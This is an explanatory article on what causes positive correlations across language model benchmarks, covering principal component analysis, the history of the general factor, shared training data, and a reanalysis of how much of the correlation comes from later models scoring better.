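# Shared training data or later models being better: what explains positive correlations across language model benchmarks

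## What is the pattern, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in very large collections of writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of four sentences most plausibly continues an everyday scene. Researchers have published thousands of benchmarks within a few years. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*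 (Federiakin, 2025) points out that the public leaderboards that collect the results typically rank models by a plain average.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others, including benchmarks whose tasks look unrelated. Several research groups have found this pattern in separate collections of scores, and there is no serious dispute that it exists. Researchers disagree about what it means, because many different causes could produce it.

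### Score matrices and correlations

The correlations come from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Real score matrices have many empty cells, because developers stop running old benchmarks on new models and seldom run new benchmarks on old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells, even after discarding the emptiest rows and columns.

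To compare two benchmarks, an analyst takes the models that have scores in both columns and computes a correlation coefficient. The standard one, the Pearson correlation, runs from −1 to +1. At +1, the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line; at 0, they have no linear relation; below 0, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other. The Spearman rank correlation replaces each score with the model's rank, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. This is useful when many models score near 100%.

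The correlation is calculated across models. A value of 0.8 between a mathematics benchmark and a law benchmark means that models that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other. It does not mean that a model gets similar percentages on both, or that the law questions involve any mathematics.

A score matrix has a positive manifold when every pair of benchmarks correlates positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) counts a pair only if at least five models have scores on both benchmarks. That minimum is low, but it is hard to raise with matrices this sparse.

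The term comes from the study of human intelligence. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman examined schoolchildren's marks and their ability to tell apart pitches, weights and shades. At one boys' school, pupils' standings in Classics, French, English and Mathematics had an average correlation of 0.71, and Spearman inferred an element common to all of them, which he called "General Intelligence". Psychologists now call it *g*.

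### From correlations to a single dimension

Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, so analysts usually summarize the correlations with principal component analysis. They first rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't count for more than the rest. They then find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, or PC1. The total variance of K rescaled benchmarks is K, so PC1's share of the variance is its own variance divided by K. A share of 100% would mean that one number per model reproduces every score exactly. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, the share is 1/K.

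In the language of matrices, PC1's variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. If all K benchmarks correlate positively and equally, at r, anyone can work it out by hand. Every row of the table then holds a single 1 (the benchmark's correlation with itself) and K − 1 copies of r. Multiplying the table by a column of ones therefore returns the same column, scaled up by 1 + (K − 1)r. That factor is the eigenvalue, and so:

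PC1's share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five benchmarks with r = 0.71 give (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 3.84 / 5, or 77%.

Real correlations are never all equal. Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021), in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*, show that the formula then still holds as a lower bound: put the average correlation in place of r, and PC1's share is at least that large. So a high PC1 share adds less to a high average correlation than it may seem to. Much of it is the same fact in another unit. The number of benchmarks matters as well, and a small set flatters the result:

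| Correlation r between every pair | PC1's share, 5 benchmarks | PC1's share, 12 benchmarks | PC1's share, 27 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.71 | 77% | 73% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Chance also inflates PC1's share of the variance. In a table of random numbers with only a few rows, some columns will correlate by accident and PC1's share will exceed 1/K. A common safeguard is Horn's parallel analysis, which generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps a component only if it explains more variance than its counterpart in nearly all of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, applies this check with 500 random tables to the scores of ten models on 23 tasks. Only the first component passes, with 95% of the variance. That figure may not be comparable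 with the others in this field. The audit describes its table as 23 by 10 and standardises the columns. If the columns are the models, the 95% measures how consistently the same tasks are hard for all ten, and it could reach 100% even if the models' ranking changed from task to task.

A general factor is similar to PC1. It is a single variable, inferred from the correlations between benchmarks, on which all benchmarks load positively. A benchmark's loading is roughly its correlation with the factor. PC1 summarises all the variance in the scores, including noise and the quirks of individual benchmarks. A factor model splits each benchmark's variance into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part of its own, and uses factors to explain only the shared part. For the same data, a general factor's share of the variance therefore tends to be somewhat smaller than PC1's, so percentages from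 the two methods are not directly comparable.

Neither method identifies a cause. Krakauer borrows psychology's distinction between *psychometric g*, the statistical finding that one component summarizes scores on a battery of tests, and *psychological g*, a real capacity that makes people do well on all of them. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether the first is evidence for the second, and several theories accept the statistical finding but deny that a single capacity causes it.

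### How strong the pattern is

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported an early measurement across many models. It used 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56 and the median was 0.6. By the formula above, that average means PC1 explains at least 58% of the variance.

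Even so, Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic". Three factors described their data better than one, and accounted for 82% of the variance: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of raw text). The factors correlated only moderately with each other, between 0.22 and 0.51. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions, tended to be better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language modelling factor (−0.50). Mostly positive correlations are thus compatible with more than one dimension.

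The evidence for three factors is limited. The factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where analysts usually look for 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same grouping of tasks. But 21 of the 29 language models came from three developers (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs), often as several sizes of one design, so the sample had fewer than 29 independent cases.

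Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies by clustering, dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then excluded models with the same number of parameters and nearly the same name, which left 591. Looser filters, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

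All correlations among Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos misquote this figure as 85%.) In people, cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four broad abilities under a general one, but that structure did not produce an interpretable solution. The model they settled on has a general factor, one further factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

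Part of the gap between models and people may come from the tests. Nine of the 12 were portions of a single benchmark, MMLU, and its three knowledge composites correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99, almost as if one test had been counted three times. This overlap should raise the average correlation, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because the three tests from outside MMLU (HellaSwag, GSM8K and WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous sentence refers to) still correlate with one another at 0.58, 0.69 and 0.95, an average of 0.74. Ilić and Gignac also point to test length. Random error lowers correlations, and long tests contain little of it. Unlike a person, a model can answer ten thousand questions without tiring. When they used only their six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

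Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models in the HELM sample date from early 2023, and half of the models in the Hugging Face sample had about seven billion parameters or fewer, which was small even then. For more recent models, the most convenient measurement is a matrix of rank correlations from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It covers 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair has at least five models in common. The median correlation is 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories.

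The web page that presents these numbers is inconsistent. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the two category medians. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, a short post on the same analysis, confirms the figures above on both points. The gap between the median correlations, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, is strikingly small. If each benchmark mostly measured skill in its own subject, the correlation should fall by far more than a tenth of a point between, for example, mathematics and coding.

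The matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled in May 2026 reaches further, to models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Many of its cells are empty, so they looked for complete blocks inside it, all of them small. One component explained 90% of the variance in a block of 42 models and 4 benchmarks, 78% in a block of 11 models and 7 benchmarks, and 90% in a block of 6 models and 13 benchmarks. In a broader check that uses only reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with a model's position on the first component. A second component, which separates long-context and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics, brings the total variance explained above 90% in every block.

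All these correlations depend heavily on which models are included, so two benchmarks have no single "true" correlation. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) shows that choosing a different subset of models can substantially change the correlation between the same two benchmarks. Epoch AI's data illustrate why. Its scores for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would put those two in the same order, so a wide span of release dates pushes correlations up. Its scores for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so their rankings can differ much more easily from one benchmark to another.

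Near-copies cause a related problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and noted that many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the model families with the most variants. The correlation between benchmarks remains under closer modelling, though. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the answers, and the one in which benchmarks have nothing in common fitted worst.

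### Why the cause matters

Researchers use the pattern in two ways, and each rests on an assumption about where it comes from.

One use of the correlations is as evidence of general ability. Ilić and Gignac argue that a general factor would suggest capabilities that extend beyond narrow specialisation, and would justify giving each model a single overall score. Epoch AI produces such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay on how well a single dimension fits the data. Epoch AI also runs the calculation in reverse, using a curve for each benchmark to convert a model's index value into an expected score. The short post on the correlation matrix goes further, describing the correlations as "pointing to a common factor driving AI capabilities", but a correlation matrix cannot establish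 that causal claim.

The same step is common in less explicit forms. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report a good result on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability. Users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics in general, and a benchmark is useful to them only so far as it indicates that. Agreement among benchmarks is reassuring if it arises because they all measure a broad ability, but it is little evidence of how a model will do on a task nobody prepared for if developers produced the agreement by preparing every new model for all of the well-known tests.

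The other use is prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. From results on only five benchmarks, they could estimate the rest of a model's public scores to within about 3.9 points. This saves money and time for companies that would otherwise spend thousands of dollars and several days on testing.

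Predicting benchmark scores can work without knowing why they correlate, as long as new models resemble old ones. So far they have. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models, using five known scores for each model and otherwise only data from before its release, and the median error was 4.8 points. But the cause of the correlations determines when such predictions will fail. If scores correlate because developers improve everything at once, the correlations will weaken as soon as some developers specialise, but they should survive if they come from an ability common to all the tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a benchmark is not unnecessary just because its scores can currently be predicted from others.

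In April 2026, Krakauer asked what causes the positive manifold. It might reflect a shared mechanism, such as the transformer (the neural network design that nearly all language models use) or the objective of predicting the next word. The general factor would then be what he calls mechanistic, and we could learn something from it about how models work. Or the positive manifold might reflect only the training text that models share, or what he calls the "trivial temporal trend of later-models-being-better", and the general factor would then be merely statistical. In his own analysis of 19 models, the pattern weakens but persists after he subtracts the effect of release date. Other possible causes are growing amounts of computation, training aimed at the kinds of task used in benchmarks, and test questions that leak into the training data.

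Spearman ran into the problem of a third variable in 1904. In one of his groups of schoolchildren, intelligence and sensory discrimination appeared negatively correlated, at −0.39 after he corrected for measurement error. Both varied strongly with age, and when he removed its influence, the correlation became +0.41.

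## Can something all models share make their benchmark scores correlate?

Most language models learn from much the same text, because every developer collects it from the same public web. Krakauer describes this overlap as "potentially inducing positive correlations through shared data rather than shared mechanism". Taken literally, this explanation cannot work, because a correlation depends on some models scoring above average and others below, and text that is identical for every model cannot lift any of them above the average. If the shared text adds 30 points to every model's law score, the mean also rises by 30 points, and the correlation between law and mathematics scores does not change.

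Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* describes the same problem in epidemiology. If everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing people who have the disease with people who don't will fail to detect that cause. In a country where everybody smoked a pack a day, smoking would still cause lung cancer, but the comparison would show only what makes some smokers more susceptible than others. In the same way, a training corpus that all the models share can be necessary for every score in the table without explaining any of the differences between models.

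### A baseline, a slope and an input

The corpus can still affect the correlations indirectly, and a simple equation makes it clear how. Write the score of model i on benchmark j as

score(i, j) = a_j + b_j · x_i + e_ij

Here a_j is a baseline for the benchmark, and x_i is something that differs between models, such as the logarithm of pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a model's main training run). The slope b_j is the number of points the benchmark gains per unit of x. The noise e_ij covers everything else, and we assume it is unrelated to x and independent across benchmarks.

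The covariance of two benchmarks is the average, over models, of the product of their deviations from their means. A model's deviation on benchmark j is b_j times its deviation in x, plus noise. Multiplying the deviations for benchmarks j and k gives four terms, and the three that contain noise average out to zero. What remains is

Cov(j, k) = b_j · b_k · Var(x)

The baselines have dropped out. To get the correlation, divide by the two standard deviations (SD, the square root of the variance), which do include noise, with SDs s_j and s_k:

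r = b_j · b_k · Var(x) / √[(b_j² · Var(x) + s_j²) · (b_k² · Var(x) + s_k²)]

Suppose the first benchmark gains 10 points per unit of input and the second gains 20, with noise of SD 5 and 10.

| Case | Covariance | SD of first benchmark | SD of second benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input SD 1 | 200 | 11.2 | 22.4 | 0.8 |
| Input SD 0.25 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 0.2 |
| Input SD 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
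| Input SD 1, second subject missing from the corpus | 0 | 11.2 | 10 | 0 |

The first three rows use the same corpus, but the correlation falls from 0.8 to zero as the models become more alike. The models in the last row differ as much as those in the first, but more compute can't raise their scores on a subject missing from their training text, so the second slope is zero.

Shared training data and later models being better can therefore both be part of the explanation. The covariance between two benchmarks is the product of their slopes on a common factor and the variance of that factor across models. Broad training text can make the slopes positive, but the variance has to come from compute, date or some other difference between models.

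A straight line in log compute describes real models fairly well, within limits. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models (pretrained models without further tuning) from 21 families. Within each family for which they had comparable data, PC1 rose linearly with log compute, and the linear fit explained over 90% of its variance. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, Ruan and colleagues use an S-curve instead of a straight line to predict harder benchmarks. They also let each family have its own efficiency in turning compute into capability. Two models with equal compute can therefore differ in x, and compute is only one candidate for what x is.

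The x in the equation need not be compute. Hardy and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form with an unobserved general factor as x, so a good fit doesn't show whether compute or a general factor explains the scores. Kearns argues that the factors found in analyses of benchmark scores mostly reflect model size, because those analyses don't include size as a variable. In his own model, size influences a set of capabilities, which then produce the scores.

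### Models that really do share a corpus

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion parameters each on the same 210 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in the same order, so the models differed only in the random numbers from which training began. The models averaged 70.1% on HellaSwag, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The standard deviation was 0.52 points on GSM8K and 1.75 on HumanEval, which has only 164 tasks. Such small differences could still correlate across benchmarks, for example if a lucky start helped a model on everything, but they would be invisible in an ordinary score matrix, where models are often tens of points apart.

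Models trained on the same data can still score differently if they differ in size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the Pile, a collection of English documents. At a given size, accuracy hardly changed from run to run, except in two runs where training had become unstable. Larger models did consistently better on the easier tests, but on four harder ones, including WinoGrande, models of every size scored about as well as guessing. The slope of accuracy against size can thus be zero even when the corpus is broad, because all the models are too small to benefit from it.

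Changing the training corpus changes how quickly performance improves with scale. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data. Their largest models then scored at about chance on two medical exam benchmarks, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and prediction of medical text improved more slowly with scale.

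Uniform training cannot create a correlation, for the reason above, but it can strengthen one that has another source. Ilić and Gignac suggest it as one reason why the general factor is stronger in language models than in people, because all text goes through the same format and learning procedure. If every model had its own slopes, with one gaining mostly in law from extra compute and another mostly in mathematics, those differences would add variance that the benchmarks do not share, and correlations would fall. A common corpus and method keep the slopes similar across models.

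### Three meanings of "shared corpus"

Much of the confusion comes from using "shared corpus" to mean three different things. In the strictest sense, every model trains on identical text, as in the *PolyPythias* runs. The identical text fixes the baselines and slopes but adds nothing to Var(x), so any correlation must come from something that differs between the models.

Commercial models are trained on overlapping corpora, but some developers have more text than others or filter out more of the junk. These differences in the amount or quality of text can create a positive correlation between benchmark scores, even without differences in compute. The overlap only ensures that they affect the same subjects.

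Some differences between corpora lower correlations. If some developers swap prose for code, for example, their models gain on programming tests and lose on others. Each independent input adds the product of its slopes to the covariance, and for the mix of text that product is negative. If we add to the first row of the table a mix that varies with SD 1, raises the first benchmark by 10 points per unit and lowers the second by 10, the covariance drops from 200 to 100 and the correlation from 0.8 to 0.27.

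"Shared training data" can also mean that a single corpus contains material for many benchmarks. This kind of sharing would matter even if no two developers had a document in common. Each could collect its own broad library, and larger models would still improve at law and mathematics together. This is the most useful sense of the phrase for explaining the positive manifold, but it doesn't explain why such different subjects should improve at similar points as models grow.

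### How a corpus could tie tasks together

One possible answer is older than computers. Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, set out to show that Spearman's evidence for general intelligence did not prove it. A British psychologist, Thomson used dice in place of mental abilities. A "boy" gets his score on one test from the total of a set of dice. For the next test, some of the dice stay on the table and the rest are new. If two tests have l dice in common, and m and k of their own, the correlation between them across many boys is

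r = l / √[(l + m)(l + k)]

Two tests with 20 and 21 dice, of which they share five, correlate at 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

Thomson then built ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to only one test, and no die counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. The predicted correlations were still all positive and formed the orderly descending pattern that Spearman took as evidence of a general factor. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson concluded that general ability could not be distinguished mathematically from overlapping smaller elements, without concluding that it is a fiction.

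Thomson leaves the shared dice on the table from one test to the next, but throws them again for each boy. If they kept the same faces for the whole class, they would add a constant to everyone's score and the correlation would be zero. Likewise, something that benchmarks have in common can make language models' scores correlate only if it varies between the models.

In Thomson's later version, known as sampling theory, the mind has a large stock of small elements called bonds, and each test draws on a random fraction of them. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) derives an expected correlation of √(p_j · p_k) between two tests that use fractions p_j and p_k of the stock. For two tests that use equal fractions to reach 0.73, the median correlation in Epoch AI's matrix, each would have to use 73% of the bonds. That is hard to believe of a law benchmark and a coding benchmark if the bonds are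 facts, but easier to believe if they are basic skills of reading and inference.

Tredoux objects that if any bond can contribute to any test, then each bond is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into parts. *Measuring mental capacity*, which is friendlier to Thomson, finds Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable, although they describe how the brain works in radically different ways. Overlap between tests is also hard to avoid. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that it seems impossible to develop a test that measures only one thing. A GSM8K problem, for instance, requires reading a paragraph of English before doing any arithmetic.

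Sampling theory fits language models badly in one respect. Thomson's dice fall independently, so one boy may have many of some elements and another boy many of quite different ones. A large model, however, usually has most of what a small one has, and more. To explain this, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model learns indivisible pieces called quanta, each a fact or basic skill that it either has or lacks. In their account, some quanta help predict far more text than others, and models learn the most frequently used ones first.

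Michaud and colleagues assume that these frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum used in proportion to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n quanta still predicts badly wherever it needs a later one, so its excess error is proportional to the summed frequencies of the quanta after n. That sum shrinks roughly as n^−α. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. If a quantum must appear a minimum number of times in the training data to be learned, n grows more slowly, as the 1/(α+1) power of the amount of data. In both cases, error falls as a smooth power law, as it does in real models, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

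Suppose one benchmark depends on the quanta ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another on those ranked 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so they share none. Three models that have learned the first 25, 55 and 95 quanta score 20%, 60% and 100% on the first benchmark and 20%, 40% and 80% on the second, a correlation of 0.98. Thomson's explanation needed overlapping elements, but here a common order of learning is enough. That order depends on how often each quantum is useful in the training corpus. The correlation still requires models that have learned different numbers of quanta, and it weakens if one benchmark's quanta all come early and the other's all come late, because models then reach 100% on the first before they score above zero on the second.

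How well the theory describes real language models is uncertain. It works on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency, where small networks learned each subtask abruptly and in roughly the expected order. To test it on language, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how a very small model predicted them, and checked whether group sizes fell at the rate the theory predicts. They measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, against an expected −1.08. This result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it. Error on most individual tokens also declines gradually as models grow. That is compatible with the theory if most tokens need several quanta, but Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

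Later work has mostly questioned the idea that quanta are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta model leaves out how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews rival accounts, including some in which learning one task triggers learning the next and others in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Such dependencies would probably strengthen the correlations between benchmarks, since a model missing one prerequisite would do worse on several tests. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its analysis, making a model about ten times larger raises its competence on pairs of skills to at least the level it previously had on single skills, so lower prediction error brings improvement across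 many combinations of skills.

Epoch AI found that benchmark scores correlate only slightly more strongly within subjects than across them. A common order of learning would explain this better than overlap between tests alone, because tests in different subjects should share fewer elements. But any single input that improves all scores would also produce a small gap, whether or not knowledge comes in quanta.

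### Removing a varying input

To find out which input supplies the variance, researchers remove a candidate and see how much correlation is left. The standard tool is the partial correlation, the same kind of correction that Spearman made for age. Call the candidate z, for example a model's release date, and let r_jz and r_kz be its correlations with the two benchmarks. Then the partial correlation p is

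p = (r − r_jz · r_kz) / √[(1 − r_jz²)(1 − r_kz²)]

The square of r_jz is the share of benchmark j's variance that a straight line in z explains. If z explains the same share R of both benchmarks, and both rise with it, the numerator becomes r − R and the denominator 1 − R. Rearranged, this gives

r = R + (1 − R)p

R is the correlation that z would produce by itself, and (1 − R)p is the contribution of everything else. In the first row of the table, compute explains 80% of each benchmark's variance, so R is 0.8. The partial correlation is zero, so the raw correlation is also 0.8. A control can reduce a correlation to zero only if R is as large as r. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 and a control explains half of each one's variance, the partial correlation is 0.46. If z explains different shares of the two benchmarks' variance, √(R_j · R_k) replaces R in the first term, and √[(1 − R_j)(1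 − R_k)] replaces 1 − R in the second.

In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks and 19 models, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, and the average correlation after detrending is 0.71. With R at a typical 0.6, the identity gives a raw correlation of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.88. (Krakauer compares the 0.71 with a raw average of 0.82, but that figure seems to come from a wider set of eight benchmarks. PC1's 90% share in the set of five implies about 0.87.) Date contributes 0.60 of the 0.88, or about two thirds. The small drop from 0.88 to 0.71 understates this contribution because 0.71 is the correlation between the residuals, which make up only 40% of the variance. Whether date causes its two thirds is a separate question, since release date is only a proxy for whatever developers changed over time.

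## How much of the correlation comes from later models being better?

Krakauer made the most direct attempt to measure how much of the correlation comes from later models being better. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 (GPT-2) and December 2025, mostly from the developers' own technical reports. The paper reports that 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, but 246 out of 546 is 45%. MMLU has scores for 30 of the 39 models, but IFEval, which tests instruction following, has scores for only four.

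Principal component analysis requires a score for every model on every benchmark, so the main results use the 19 models that have scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Leaving out GPQA Diamond gives a second set of 22 models. The 19 models cover a much shorter period than the 39, because they exclude GPT-2 and 14 of them came out between March 2023 and September 2024.

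PC1, which Krakauer calls *G*, explains 90% of the variance in the five benchmarks and weights them almost equally. He scales *G* from 0, for Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100, for o1-preview, and writes that it rises monotonically with release date. His own numbers don't quite fit this, since GPT-4 scores 58 but came out in March 2023, four months before Llama 2. Newer models in this sample are usually better, with some large exceptions.

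### How detrending works

Detrending starts by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores:

score = α + β · release date + residual

The slope β is the average gain per year, which ranges from 9 points on MMLU to 34 on MATH. A model's residual is its score minus the score expected for its release date. Suppose the expected score on MATH is 50% when a model comes out, and the model scores 60%. Its residual is +10. A year later the expected score is 84%, so a new model that scores 80% has a residual of −4, even though it is better at mathematics than the first model.

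The line accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, with the other three benchmarks in between. Krakauer then correlates the residuals, which gives partial correlations because he adjusts every benchmark for the same variable. A positive partial correlation means that models that score better than expected for their release date in, for example, mathematics tend to do so in coding too.

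All ten correlations stay positive. The strongest are between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.90) and between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.86), and the weakest is between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (0.47). Only the first component passes Horn's parallel analysis.

| | Five benchmarks, 19 models | Four benchmarks, 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share, raw scores | 90% | 93% |
| PC1's share, detrended | 77% | 81% |
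| Mean correlation, raw scores (implied by PC1) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mean correlation, detrended | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The raw averages in the third row are calculated from PC1's share, because Krakauer doesn't report any for these benchmarks alone. They are upper limits, which the true averages reach only if all the correlations are equal. The true averages should be close to these limits, though, because the same formula turns the detrended 77% into 0.71, which matches the average Krakauer reports.

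### The trend's share of the correlation

Krakauer concludes that the positive manifold "survives completely" when the time trend is removed. The correlations do all remain positive, but the trend accounted for roughly two thirds of the original correlation. Krakauer does not calculate this share. It follows from the identity r = R + (1 − R)p, where r is the original correlation, p is the correlation after the trend is removed, and R is the share of each benchmark's variance that date explains. The identity fits his averages if R is 0.57.

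The estimate assumes that date matters equally for all five benchmarks and that the trend is a straight line. The trend's share would be 56% if R were 0.47 for all five, as it is for GSM8K, and 78% if R were 0.72, as it is for GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer publishes all the figures needed to do the calculation for these two benchmarks. The trend contributes √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58 to their correlation, and everything else contributes √(0.53 × 0.28) × 0.47 = 0.18. The trend therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total correlation of 0.76.

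These numbers are all imprecise because they come from only 19 models. By the usual approximation, a partial correlation of 0.71 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.88. For the weakest pair, with a partial correlation of 0.47, the interval is from 0 to 0.77. R is also uncertain, and an estimate of 60% is compatible with values from 24% to 83%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and many come from the same few developers. We can rule out that the five benchmarks are unrelated once date is removed, but we can't tell whether the trend accounts for half of the correlation or four fifths.

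### Comparing models of about the same age

Another way to remove the trend is to compare only models that came out at about the same time. Krakauer divides the timeline into four periods and repeats the analysis in each. The first and last periods have too few models for the set of five benchmarks.

| Period | PC1's share, four benchmarks | PC1's share, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
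| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

The "rise and fall" in the paper's title refers to *G*, which Krakauer says peaked while all developers followed the same approach of training larger models on more data, and fell when they began to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning or in code. He attributes the drop from 92% to 77% to "real architectural divergence" because "there is almost no temporal trend within a six-month epoch".

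Only the later of those two periods lasts six months. The earlier one lasts thirteen, and Krakauer's line for MATH rises by 37 points in thirteen months. So PC1's share should be higher in the earlier period even if the models were no less specialised.

We can estimate how much higher. If models are spread evenly over a window of time, the variance of their release dates grows with the square of the window's length. So does R / (1 − R), the ratio of the variance that date explains to the variance it doesn't. Suppose R is 0.6 over a window of two years, and the partial correlation is always 0.71. The identity then gives the following values for five benchmarks:

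| Window | Variance explained by date (R) | Correlation | Trend's share of the correlation | PC1's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 93% | 0.98 | 95% | 98% |
| Two years | 60% | 0.88 | 68% | 91% |
| Thirteen months | 31% | 0.80 | 38% | 84% |
| Six months | 9% | 0.74 | 12% | 79% |
| One day | 0% | 0.71 | 0% | 77% |

Shortening the window from thirteen months to six lowers PC1's share from 84% to 79%. So about a third of Krakauer's 15-point fall would occur even if the models became no more or less specialised.

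Chance could account for the rest. By the formula, shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of about 0.9 and 0.7. With seven models in each period, a difference of that size between two correlations is less than one standard error. Averaging over ten pairs of benchmarks reduces the error somewhat, but less than ten independent pairs would, because all ten use the same seven models. Krakauer tests each period for a general factor, and both clearly have one, but these tests don't compare the two periods.

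Krakauer looks for a turning point in another way, by adding the models one at a time in order of release and recalculating PC1 after each. On four benchmarks, PC1's share of the variance peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. A permutation test, which shuffles this sequence of values 10,000 times, gives the turning point a p-value of 0.004. But consecutive values share all models except one, so the sequence drifts smoothly whether or not there is a real turning point, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. The test will therefore find turning points in almost any such sequence. He mentions the overlap as a caveat.

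The evidence from the first and last periods is weaker still. The "rise" starts from a period with only three models. For the last period, Krakauer points to a second eigenvalue of 1.88 as a sign of a second dimension, because analysts often keep components with eigenvalues above 1. But the eigenvalues for four benchmarks should add up to 4, and his add up to about 5.3. Rescaling them lowers the second to 1.41. The period's four models can differ in only three independent directions, so even unrelated benchmarks would give three eigenvalues averaging 1.33. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test the idea.

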